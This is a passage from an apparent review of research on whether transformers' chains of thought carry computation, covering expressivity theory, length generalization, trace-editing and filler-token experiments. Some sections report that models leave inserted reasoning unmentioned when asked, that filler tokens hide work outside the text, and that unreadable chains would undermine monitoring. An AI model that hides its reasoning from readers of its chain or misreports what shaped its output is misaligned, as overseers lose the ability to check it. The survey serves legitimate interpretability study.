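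### Correct traces, a true rule and familiar inputs

All the positive results for traces assume that the learner is given complete, correct traces generated by one of its candidates. Worked solutions written by people skip steps, and a theorem may have several valid proofs, whereas the deterministic results allow only one right token at each point. Joshi and colleagues leave open how to extend their framework to cases where no candidate fits exactly.

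The bounds also hold for whichever fitting candidate the learner chooses, so they are weak for a large transformer, which can represent far more rules than a table with 45 entries can. A transformer would learn from as few examples as a learner limited to such tables only if its training favoured compact rules over long lists that fit the same traces, and these theorems don't show that training does this.

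The guarantees also require test prompts to come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Suppose a learner is trained only on traces of adding 1 to random 20-digit binary strings. Only about one string in a million requires carrying past the leftmost digit, so the training data will probably never show the rule for that step. The missing rule will rarely cause errors on other random 20-digit strings, but it is needed for one in eight random three-digit strings. The guarantees also don't cover chains longer than those in training.

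In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model writes its own traces. Anyone with the correct answers could compute the reward, so the hardness results for answer-only supervision apply here too. Under the same cryptographic assumptions, no efficient form of reinforcement learning on final answers can learn every repeated linear rule from scratch. But laboratories start with models already trained on many worked solutions, and real tasks may be much easier than the worst case. Joshi and colleagues pose as an open problem how few traces a learner needs if it also has unlimited answers, which is roughly the laboratories' situation.

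Rewarding only correct final answers is provably enough to teach a repeated step in at least one simple case. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that a one-layer linear transformer trained this way to follow links through a network learns a procedure that follows one link at a time and also works on longer chains. This happens only if enough of the training problems are short, and learning becomes infeasible as short problems become very rare. This is probably because an untrained model would almost never earn a reward on a long problem. A model that chooses among three links at random follows a two-step path correctly one time in nine, but a twenty-step path only once in about 3.5 billion attempts.

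These results show why a shared procedure would help with new subjects, but not that training finds one. If fifty subjects each needed their own step function with a VC dimension of 100, learning them all would take about 5,000 traces, before constants and accuracy factors. One such function that served all fifty would take about 100. But a learner trained only on mathematics has the same problem as the one trained on 20-digit strings. It may never have practised a step that mathematics rarely requires, such as weighing two conflicting witness statements, and good results on new mathematics problems wouldn't reveal the gap.

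## Small transformers trained on serial tasks, and whether they run past their training length

The guarantees from learning theory cover new problems that resemble the training problems, including in length. An algorithm should also work on much longer problems, as the rule for long addition does. To find out whether transformers learn such algorithms, researchers train small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so that they know exactly what the training data contains, and then test the models on longer problems. Staying correct on longer problems is called length generalization.

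### Four tasks, with and without a chain

A more basic question is whether small transformers can learn serial tasks at all. Li and colleagues, who proved the result about one logic gate per token, also trained models on four tasks, with up to 12 layers:

| Task | What the model computes | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | the remainder of a long sum after division by 2 or by 7 | the remainder so far |
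| Permutation composition | the order of five objects after a series of arbitrary rearrangements | the order after each one |
| Iterated squaring | a number squared again and again, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime | each result (starting from 2 with the prime 997: 4, 16, 256, 731) |
| Circuit value | the output of a network of logic gates | the type, inputs and output of each gate |

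Modular addition is in TC0, so a shallow model can in principle do it in one pass. Theorists believe that the other three have no shallow solution. Each model trained on a single problem length and saw up to 64 million fresh examples. These are the accuracies without a chain, in percent, with the problem length in brackets:

| Task | Layers | Shortest | Next shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
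| Five objects | 12 | 100 (3) | 21 (6) | 20 (36) |
| Five objects | 1 | 72 (3) | 20 (6) | 20 (36) |
| Iterated squaring | 12 | 52 (6) | 25 (14) | 11 (126) |
| Iterated squaring | 1 | 19 (6) | 14 (14) | 12 (126) |
| Circuit value | 12 | 100 (7) | 100 (15) | 66 (63) |
| Circuit value | 1 | 100 (7) | 66 (15) | 62 (63) |
| Addition, remainder after 2 | 3 | 100 (7) | 50 (15) | 49 (127) |
| Addition, remainder after 7 | 3 | 15 (7) | 16 (15) | 14 (127) |

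Guessing would score 20 percent on the five objects, 50 percent on remainders after division by 2 and 14 percent on remainders after division by 7, so many of these models learned nothing useful. The table is poor evidence for the limit on serial work, because the models also failed at modular addition, which isn't inherently serial. Twelve layers are also plenty for combining six rearrangements, which takes three rounds of merging in pairs, but the models didn't learn that method in training.

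A chain gives the model extra training labels as well as more steps. Li and colleagues separate the two with a third condition, called "hint", in which the model trains on the same intermediate results as labels but never reads them back. Hints were enough for shallow models to learn modular addition at moderate lengths. On the three serial tasks, the chain always beat the hints, by a very large margin when the model had few layers, and only the chain solved the five-object task well. The extra labels therefore can't explain the gain on those tasks.

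A chain counted as correct only if the model predicted every token correctly, given the correct tokens before it. A model that passes this test would also write the whole chain correctly by itself if it always chose its most probable token. But since each model was given problems of only one length, the experiment can't show whether any of them would have written correct chains for longer problems.

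### A programming language for what carries over

Length generalization can fail simply because many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. If a model has only seen 50 positions, its vector for position 51 is untrained. Researchers can fix this by starting each training example at a random position. Even then, models still fail on longer inputs for many tasks, and theorists have had some success at predicting which tasks these are.

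Their main tool is C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what attention does easily. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can check which token is there, count how many positions so far meet a condition, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine the results with AND, OR and NOT. For example, it can test whether a string of parentheses balances by checking that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. The same program works for strings of any length. An extended version, C-RASP[Pos], can also look back a fixed distance (at the previous token, say) and use repeating patterns of positions.

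A C-RASP program can find the 73rd token of a text, because it can count up to a fixed number. But in general it can't calculate a position and then look up the token there, and it can't find the most recent of several matching tokens. It also can't compute parity unless it has a chain of thought.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) connected this kind of language to learning in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They consider a hypothetical learner that sees every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all, where "simplest" favours operations that work the same way everywhere in the text. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the learner's transformer is also correct on longer inputs once the training length is large enough.

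Real training only loosely resembles what the theory assumes, but the predictions hold up fairly well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate up to 500 on pattern-recognition tasks within C-RASP, and got steadily worse with length on tasks outside it. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) likewise reports failures on tasks that contain parity or a search for the latest relevant symbol. However, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that transformers don't generalize on certain variants of parity, even though these have C-RASP programs. The theory also gives no bound on how long the training examples must be, and no general method can compute one.

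### Two ways to write out parity

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, by Oliver Kraus, Yash Sarrof and colleagues, applies this theory to chains of thought. Parity is a good example because the obvious chain for computing it is the wrong one to use.

The obvious chain records the result so far after each bit. For the input 1101 it runs odd, even, even, odd. To write each token, the model must work out which bit of the input comes next and find it, and this is the kind of lookup that C-RASP lacks. The alternative is to write a token only when the result changes:

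1. If the chain is empty, write "even".
2. If the chain has no more tokens than the input has 1s, write the opposite of the last token.
3. If the chain has one token more than the input has 1s, write a separator, repeat the token before it as the answer, and stop.

| Tokens in the chain | 1s in the input | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | even |
| 1 | 3 | odd |
| 2 | 3 | even |
| 3 | 3 | odd |
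| 4 | 3 | separator, then the answer "odd" |

The model only has to compare two counts and look at the previous token, so it never needs to find a particular bit. Kraus and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 30 bits. Those that learned this format stayed accurate up to 60 bits, and those that learned the obvious format didn't. Both chains are correct and easy to state, so having a correct procedure to imitate isn't enough to keep a model accurate on longer strings.

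### Any number of steps, but only a few counts

In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) also solve parity by counting, but their model subtracts 1s in pairs. With four 1s, the model writes "subtract two" twice, reaches zero, and accepts. With three, it overshoots to minus one, where no rule applies, and rejects.

This is a tiny counter machine, a program with a few whole-number counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that counter machines can carry out any computation. Each token in the chain records one move of the machine, and the model recovers the value of every counter by counting the moves so far, which is easy in C-RASP. So a C-RASP program with a chain of thought can run any algorithm if its input is given as counts, such as a number written in unary (a row of identical marks).

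This no longer works if the order of the symbols matters. Jiang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program with a chain can recognize palindromes, strings that read the same in both directions. The chain can access the input only through a fixed number of counts. To recognize 200-bit palindromes, the program would have to distinguish about 10³⁰ possible first halves, but ten counts over 200 symbols can take at most about 10²³ combinations of values.

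Kraus and colleagues use the same bottleneck to prove a broader limit. Any yes-or-no problem that C-RASP[Pos] can solve with a chain of thought, however long, is in TC0. One pass of a transformer is already in TC0, so this seems to imply that chain of thought adds no serial power that carries over to longer problems. It also seems to contradict the result of Jiang and colleagues, whose chains can run any algorithm on unary input.

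The proof shows why there is no contradiction. Everything the chain uses from an input of length n fits into a number of bits proportional to log n, so there are only polynomially many possible summaries of the input. A shallow circuit can compute the summary and look up the chain's final answer in a table. The table is built into the circuit, and the proof doesn't require a way to compute its entries. This is non-uniform TC0, which allows a different circuit, and so a different table, for each input length. The same freedom earlier allowed a separate transformer for each length to solve a problem no algorithm can solve.

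There is only one unary input of each length, so the table for that length needs a single entry, "yes" or "no". Every unary problem is therefore in non-uniform TC0, including the unsolvable ones. Under a uniform definition, where one efficient procedure must generate the circuits for all lengths, the theorem would be false, because the chains of Jiang and colleagues can also solve unary problems that take more than polynomial time.

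So the theorem limits how much of the input a chain can use, not how many serial steps it can take. A chain can work for as long as necessary on a few counts, but it can't keep returning to a long input for new details. Tracking five cups requires returning to the input, because each swap and its position in the list matter. If non-uniform TC0 doesn't contain NC1, no chain in C-RASP[Pos] can track five cups over lists of every length.

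For a problem outside TC0, the theorem guarantees that the idealized learner keeps failing at some schedule of test lengths. Those lengths could be vastly longer than the training examples, so the theorem doesn't rule out success at twice the training length.

### What a special positional encoding changes

Jiang and colleagues avoid the bottleneck by changing how the model represents position. A relative positional encoding adjusts the attention between two tokens based on their positions. Common versions, such as RoPE and ALiBi, don't help because C-RASP[Pos] already covers them. The proof uses a much stranger encoding, which takes the current position in binary, drops everything up to and including the leftmost zero, and uses the remaining digits to select positions at the start of the text.

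For example, 43 is 101011 in binary, which leaves 1011. At position 43, attention can therefore single out positions 1, 3 and 4. If the input is 1011, these are exactly the positions of its 1s. The model writes filler tokens until such a match occurs. The length of the text then encodes where all the 1s are, as a number that a counter machine can work with. The same encoding works for every algorithm, so this gives both full universality and length generalization.

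An input of 20 bits requires at least two million tokens before the main computation begins, and each additional bit doubles that number.

Kraus and colleagues trained small models on lengths of up to 100, and the models learned five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing primes and checking products. At lengths 201 to 300, accuracy was at least 99.7 percent with unary numbers and 100 percent with binary numbers and a special encoding. Without that encoding, models using binary numbers got 64 to 95 percent right at the training lengths, at most 0.4 percent at lengths 101 to 200, and none at greater lengths. The theory predicts this collapse, but they note that nobody has yet trained a language model with such an encoding.

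### Signposts and a log of changes

Kraus and colleagues keep ordinary positional encodings and let the vocabulary grow. Every square of a Turing machine's tape gets its own token, which they call a signpost. A model that needs square 4 can look for tokens that match signpost 4, without working out any positions. In C*-RASP, the version of the language that allows this, a program can check whether two signposts match or are neighbours but can't give any particular signpost its own meaning. The rule the model learns therefore applies to signposts that never appeared together in training.

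The machine may have written on the same square many times, so the model must find the latest symbol there as well as the right square. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction did this by giving later tokens a small bonus, but C-RASP can't pick out the latest match. Here the model instead records each change as a pair of old and new symbols, so the order of the changes doesn't matter.

When the machine that adds 1 to a binary number runs three times on 1011, the last digit changes from 1 to 0, then to 1, then back to 0. The symbol 1 was there at the start, was written once more and was replaced twice, so its balance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The symbol 0 was written twice and replaced once, so its balance is 2 − 1 = 1. The current symbol is always the only one with a balance of 1, so the square now holds 0. This is correct, since 11 + 3 = 14, which is 1110 in binary.

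Each step of the machine takes four tokens: the state, the signpost, a separator and the change. With this format, Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that generalizes to runs longer than those in training, using a chain whose length is proportional to the running time. The weak point is that the proof requires an endless supply of signposts. They estimate that a real model needs only half as many signposts as its context window has tokens, but for a million-token window that is still 500,000 signposts, five times the size of a 100,000-token vocabulary.

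In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary training by gradient descent can teach a transformer to track rearrangements with a chain of thought. They also prove that the algebraic structure of the task determines how far beyond its training length the transformer stays correct. Repeatedly training the transformer on its own solutions can extend this range. Their proof also needs a growing set of labels for the individual steps.

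### Do the formats help in practice?

Kraus and colleagues tested their formats on models with 25 million parameters, trained on problems of up to 30 steps. Signposts alone kept the models accurate to about 1.7 times the training length when tracking five objects, and adding the log of changes improved the results further. Signposts also helped markedly with evaluating logical formulas. When the training length was 50, results on the five-object task were much worse, and only one training run generalized.

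In a version with two kinds of object, the first error in each chain gives some insight into the cause. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors, such as applying the wrong swap. On longer lists, the main remaining error was updating the state incorrectly after writing down the correct swap, and the log of changes largely prevented it. Both effects match the theory's predictions.

The results make the method look slightly better than it is. Each curve shows the best three runs out of 21, chosen on a validation set that included problems longer than those in training. In the formula task, the signposts also give the order in which to evaluate the parts and identify which earlier results to combine, so whoever adds them has already parsed the formula.

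The formats also helped three pretrained models, with 7, 24 and 70 billion parameters, when the prompt included only five worked examples and used ordinary numbers as signposts. The advantage generally grew as the problems lengthened from 10 steps to 30. Without signposts, the models sometimes did worse than guessing on longer problems because they stopped following the instructions. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any steps. They did much better when comments in the program recorded each change, such as "1 -> 0".

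### Copying the whole tape

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, take a less economical approach. At every step, the model copies out the entire state of the work with a small change. In this format, the earlier sum of 347 and 285 looks like this, with a letter marking each digit that the model is working on (a for 0, b for 1, and so on):

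| What remains to add | Carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 347 + 285 | | |
| 34h + 28f | 1 | 2 |
| 3e + 2i | 1 | 32 |
| d + c | 0 | 632 |

Each line contains everything the model needs to produce the next one. The 150-million-parameter model also uses a positional encoding called Hard-ALiBi, in which some attention heads attend only to the last few tokens and the others attend to the whole context but get no information about position. Earlier work had shown that this encoding helps with copying.

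| Task | Training length | Test length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplication by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplication by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Fitting a line by gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

This is good evidence that transformers can learn several quite different procedures and run them some way past their training length. It is weaker evidence for the title's claim of universality. Hou and colleagues trained models on ten randomly generated Turing machines, and the models were almost always right on tapes two to three times longer than in training, but the test covered only a single step at a time. Accuracy on long addition problems varied a good deal between training runs, and the researchers acknowledge that some results get worse soon after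 the training length.

Copying can also fail. In the construction that Hou and colleagues prove correct, the model keeps its place by matching the last few tokens against the previous line, which doesn't work if the same sequence occurs twice. The chance that any run of six digits repeats in a random 100-digit number is under half a percent, so random test problems would hardly ever expose this weakness, but a one followed by 99 zeros would. Kraus and colleagues object that a method that forbids such repetition can't be fully universal. Copying everything also takes many tokens, roughly 15,000 for one addition of two 100-digit numbers.

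However, the model reads only the latest 500 of those 15,000 tokens at a time, which is enough for the current line and the one before. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku model also kept its context short during very long runs, by replacing its history with a summary. Both results suggest that the main obstacle is having to search a longer text than the model trained on, rather than the number of steps. A model can repeat a learned step for a very long time if the information it needs is always nearby and looks as it did in training. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) fits this explanation. On parity and on tracking variables, a model that carried its state forward through a recurrent mechanism generalized to longer problems better than one using chain of thought, though both were perfect at the training lengths.

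### From small models to large ones

The most important gap in the evidence on the general-procedure hypothesis is that people who already knew the algorithm wrote nearly all these training chains, so the experiments test whether a model can continue a procedure, not whether it would find one. Each small model also learned only one task, so none could have shared a procedure between subjects.

*The Imitation Game* (2025) trained a larger, pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on computer-generated chains that imitate a Turing machine, with small uniform steps and an explicit line that fetches each value before using it. On individual tasks, the model generalized to longer problems better than with earlier training methods, and it outperformed the much larger DeepSeek-R1. This required the Turing-machine features but not a humanlike style of thinking. A pretrained model can therefore learn such a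 format, but the method still came from the programs that generated the training chains.

The small models' failures are just as hard to extrapolate to large models. A large model has trained on many numbered lists, tables and program logs, and can label its own steps if that helps. It may also have trained on chains far longer than most problems require, but the theory can't predict whether those were long enough, because it can't give the training length at which generalization begins. The theory's idealized learner also trains on every input up to some length, which a large model does not.

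Errors in large models are also harder to diagnose. Kraus and colleagues could separate copying errors from updating errors because each token in their chains had one correct value. Chains in ordinary prose lack this property, so when a large model gets a long problem wrong, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacks the procedure or has it but misread an earlier step.

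## Whether the written tokens carry the computation

Researchers designed the small models' chains to hold the state of the work, but large models write mostly ordinary prose that nobody designed for this purpose, so it takes experiments to find out whether it does the same. Researchers usually change the text partway through and check how the answer changes. The results look contradictory. Some edits ruin the answer, many have almost no effect, and a model can even benefit from training on traces that belong to other problems. Part of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: whether the model uses the text, whether the text means the same thing to the model as to a reader, and whether the text describes all of the model's reasoning.

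### A working memory in code

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) separates these questions using the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The next number is always the first number so far times the last, plus the second times the second-last, and so on through the list. For example, 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

Suppose a program forgets everything between steps, so it has to write each number down and read the list back. Suppose also that it adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads. Its trace is

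11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52

and it reports the answer 42. If someone changes the 15 to 16, the next entries become 26 and 58, and the program reports 48.

| Question | Answer for this program |
|---|---|
| Does it use the text? | Yes, since changing one entry changes the answer |
| Does the text mean what it says? | No, since "15" stands for 5 |
| Does the text describe all the work? | No, since the multiplying and adding never appear |

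The trace works well as working memory but is a poor explanation of the computation. A program that computed two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second could work with an even less complete trace: 1, 5, 42.

The hypothesis that a model carries out a procedure over tokens requires that the model use the text it writes. The hypothesis could still be true if the text were in a code that people couldn't read, but it would then be hard to monitor the model by reading its chain of thought.

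### Changing a single step

Edits are most informative when the researchers know in advance what the new answer should be. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models lists of facts about invented names and asked questions that took two to six lookups. For example, a model might have to find Mib's teacher, Tosk, and then Tosk's neighbour, Vun. The researchers then replaced "Tosk" in the model's written steps with "Pell", whose neighbour is Gorb. A model that works from its own text should now answer "Gorb".

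Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, gave the predicted answer in 88.2 percent of 873 such edits. This is evidence that the model used the meaning of the new name as it continued, because a meaningless disturbance might have changed the answer to anything.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also replaced the model's internal vectors at the tokens of the step, without changing the text. At layer 8, this produced the predicted answer in 76.9 percent of cases, against 11.3 percent when they put the same vectors at random positions. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the model's own steps matter. But text editing is arguably the more direct test of whether written tokens carry the state, because when vectors are replaced at one layer, later tokens can still attend to the original name in the layers below. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the problems got longer,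 and its rate on the vector test fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six.

Experiments that edit more natural chains have a serious confound, because the chain often contains the final answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of four sizes on questions that require combining several passages. Replacing the answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage made 40 to 64 percent of correct answers wrong, even though the model could still see all the evidence. Deleting a step did so in only 5 to 16 percent of cases. A model that copies its answer from the end of the trace is using the text, but this doesn't show that it used the earlier steps to reach that answer.

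Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When he first removed the line that states the answer, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost always failed if correct working ended in a wrong answer line, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1 percent of the time. On a small set of problems whose chains didn't restate the answer and defined the key quantities early, corrupting the early steps lowered accuracy by 77 points, so steps can matter a great deal if the model can't get the same information elsewhere.

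A model can usually do without any single written step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on a single step hardly ever had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy, since the model can recover what it needs from other steps. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), replacing a random step with unrelated text from other chains lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and replacing a step that the researchers had picked out lowered it by 0.2 points.

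*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) shows why such results are easy to misread. Corrupting what the trace said about a molecule's functional groups (the parts that largely determine how it reacts) changed 1 to 11 percent of answers, while corrupting the same information in the question changed 16 to 78 percent. The models evidently took these facts from the question. But the trace as a whole still mattered, since swapping all of it changed about 30 percent of previously correct answers in one experiment.

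### Inserting bad thoughts

Two studies of recovery reach nearly opposite conclusions. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. The inserted text was empty rambling, work on an unrelated question, work on a slightly different question, or a wrong solution. They used mathematics, science and programming questions to test models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

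Every kind of insertion lowered accuracy, by as much as 92 percent of its original value. Most of the models could identify a thought as irrelevant when asked, but they followed it when it appeared as their own. The largest model continued with the wrong topic in 28 of the 30 failures that the researchers read. With short irrelevant thoughts, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when that text was a wrong solution or a full solution to the slightly different question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level.

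von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, instead used problems that every model in the study could solve. They took each model's own correct chain, cut it off at one of five points, changed the text there, and let the model go on. Six of their seven interventions altered or added only one step, for example by inserting a false mathematical fact, random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The nine models nearly always recovered. One responded to a passage about slavery by noting that its problem was about a two-digit number.

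The studies share several models, so their results probably differ because of the design. In the later study, the model usually had a good deal of its own correct work to go back to, whereas in the earlier one it had only the inserted thought. On logic problems in the later study, adding "Wait" after an unrelated opening improved recovery by about 21 points when the interruption came a tenth of the way through the chain, but by only about 7 near the end. The models apparently needed more help when they had less of their own work to return to.

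Recovery therefore doesn't show that the written tokens play no part in the computation. A program that notices a corrupted entry in its memory and recomputes it is still using that memory. Recovery also took more text, as the average chain grew by 53 to 665 percent after the Wikipedia insertion, depending on the model.

The most damaging intervention overall was paraphrasing the chain so far, which kept its content but changed its style. The paraphrases removed most expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8 percent of their sentences instead of the usual 15 percent or so. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter chains. The damage suggests that the chain's stated mathematical content isn't all that matters. Words like "wait" seem to work partly as control flow, making the model more likely to check its work.

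Models often fail to report these effects when asked. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning that changed models' outputs, then asked the models to explain the change. With the most extreme hints, they failed to mention the inserted reasoning more than 90 percent of the time.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group has produced the most striking evidence that traces can help without meaning anything. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Some models learned from solutions alone. Others learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, before giving the solution. A third group trained on shuffled traces, which paired each maze and its correct solution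 with the search steps for a different maze.

On new mazes of the same kind, the models trained on solutions alone found a valid path 10.0 percent of the time. Models trained with correct traces succeeded 79.9 percent of the time. Those trained with shuffled traces succeeded 83.3 percent of the time, although none of the traces they wrote was a valid search of the maze they were given. The advantage of shuffled traces over correct ones was larger when models were trained on cave-like mazes and tested on caves of a different style, with success rates of 95.4 percent and 62.1 percent respectively.

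The models trained on correct traces hadn't really learned A* either. In a separate experiment, the training traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy was 67.8 percent on new mazes in that range but only 16.2 percent on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. The share of correct answers with a valid trace also dropped, from 87.9 to 51.8 percent. On the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning on final answers raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

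The maze results are good evidence that a model can answer correctly without writing a valid-looking trace, and that such a trace doesn't prove the model is running the algorithm the trace imitates. They are weaker evidence against the idea that text can hold working state, because the maze task may not need a serial chain. In principle, a model can find a path among 900 cells in about ten rounds by joining stretches of path into ones twice as long in each round.

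The shuffled traces may have helped by giving the model more room. In training, their tokens contained no information about the maze at hand, so the model couldn't learn to read its state from them. But every token also gives the model another position at which to compute, and the hidden vectors at that position can draw on the maze description. (Learning to predict search steps may also have taught the models general facts, such as which cells are neighbours.)

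### What blank tokens can do

Theorists study this extra room by adding "padding", blank tokens between the question and the answer. Padding is like a chain of thought in which every token is the same. The model still computes a vector at each position, but because the tokens are known in advance, nothing from the last layer gets back to the first. Padding therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but doesn't add sequential steps.

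Width is useful for some problems. To check whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a model can assign one blank token to each of the million possible triples. The tokens all look up and add their three numbers at the same time, and the last position checks whether any of the sums is zero. Blank tokens don't help in the same way with a serial task like the five cups.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. It can't solve more, because a polynomially longer input still gives a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. To show that it can solve all of them, they use a logic that can express exactly the problems in TC0. Its formulas make statements about positions in the text, such as "for most pairs of positions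 i and j, the tokens there are equal". If a formula has k variables and the input has n tokens, about n^k blank tokens are enough to give every combination of positions its own token. Each layer then evaluates one more level of the formula for all combinations at once.

Transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can solve exactly the problems in P, so written steps are more powerful than blank padding tokens unless TC0 equals P. Padding adds serial power only if the model also becomes deeper, for example by running a block of layers repeatedly. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the TC0 result for fixed depth doesn't depend on the type of attention or the size of the vectors, within reasonable limits. But with a constant number of bits per number, padding reaches only AC0.

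Deployed models have become better at using filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on common benchmarks. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Ryan Greenblatt, December 2025) reports that adding text like "1 2 3" raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems from 45 to 51 percent when it had to answer immediately.

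In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 percent. They converted each hidden vector at the filler positions into the tokens it most resembled, and found the intermediate values there. These values appeared in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model answered without filler. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. The filler computation looked like one ordinary pass spread over more positions, as the theory of padding suggests.

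The filler positions also affected the answer. When the researchers copied the contents stored at these positions from one system of equations to another, the answer changed in 35 percent of cases, but it changed to the first system's answer in only 6 percent. These models did relevant work that did not appear in the text, so a chain of thought need not describe everything a model computes.

Some of the gain from filler doesn't come from extra computation on the problem. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and measured gains from filler of up to 13 points. For one model on multiplication, the gain persisted even when the filler positions were blocked from attending to the question. Those positions can't have been working on the problem, but they may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

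### Style or state

Drawing on results like the shuffled mazes, *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, objects to reading phrases such as "aha" as signs of insight. On this view, a trace may be mostly style, because people write such phrases when they work through problems, and a model trained on their writing will produce them whether or not anything corresponding happens inside it.

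Some evidence from large models supports this. A survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, describes one analysis which found that models reflecting while answering mostly confirm the answer they already have. But von Recum and colleagues' paraphrasing experiment suggests that some of the style has a function, at least when it prompts a check.

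The main reply comes from tasks that are too serial for one pass. Suppose a model can track five cups through a long list of swaps when it writes a chain, but not when it answers directly or after equally long filler. The filler provides the same number of extra positions, so the chain's advantage must come from the content of its tokens. Li and colleagues' small models, described earlier, solved the five-object task well only with a chain. The evidence for large models is less direct. Baherwani and colleagues found that filler couldn't match ordinary chain of thought, and that filler gave Qwen3-235B no benefit on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models do no deeper work per token than the models they were trained from, and that the reasoning models' gains come from longer contexts.

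This reply establishes that the tokens carry state, but the state could still be in a code like the one that writes 15 for 5. The reply also applies only to tasks that are too serial, and many benchmark problems may not be. Boman proposes comparisons that could show whether the written tokens carry the computation in a given task: a direct answer, the model's own trace, a correct trace from another source, a trace with one small error, and an irrelevant trace of the same length. He has not yet reported any results.

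## Experiments on whether reasoning learned in one subject carries to others

A model could use its chain of thought to work out answers and still follow a separate procedure for each subject. The most direct way to check is to train the model on one subject and test it on others. If it learns a general way to split up problems and check results from training on mathematics, it should also improve at chemistry questions and logic puzzles.

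These experiments use two main kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on worked solutions, which usually come from a stronger model. It learns to predict each token of a solution from the tokens before it, which makes this a form of trace supervision. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions with correct answers more likely and the others less likely.

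A model's score in a new subject can rise for reasons other than a shared procedure. The model may have met the subject in pretraining (its initial training on a large amount of text), so that almost any further practice brings out the old knowledge. It may have learned only to put its answer in the place the marking program checks. Or it may have learned to write longer answers, which can help with hard problems in any subject.

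Answer format can greatly affect scores. In *D-CoT*, Ubukata (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on about 5,000 examples of structured reasoning about topics such as corporate politics, supply chains and crises at public events. With the same prompt, the model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, rose from 43.0 to 52.8 percent. But before training, the model gave no readable answer to 31 percent of the questions, probably because it often reached the output length limit, compared with 4 percent afterwards. If unanswered questions are scored at the 25 percent expected from guessing, the gain shrinks from 9.8 points to 3.1.

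### Demonstrations with wrong numbers and shuffled steps

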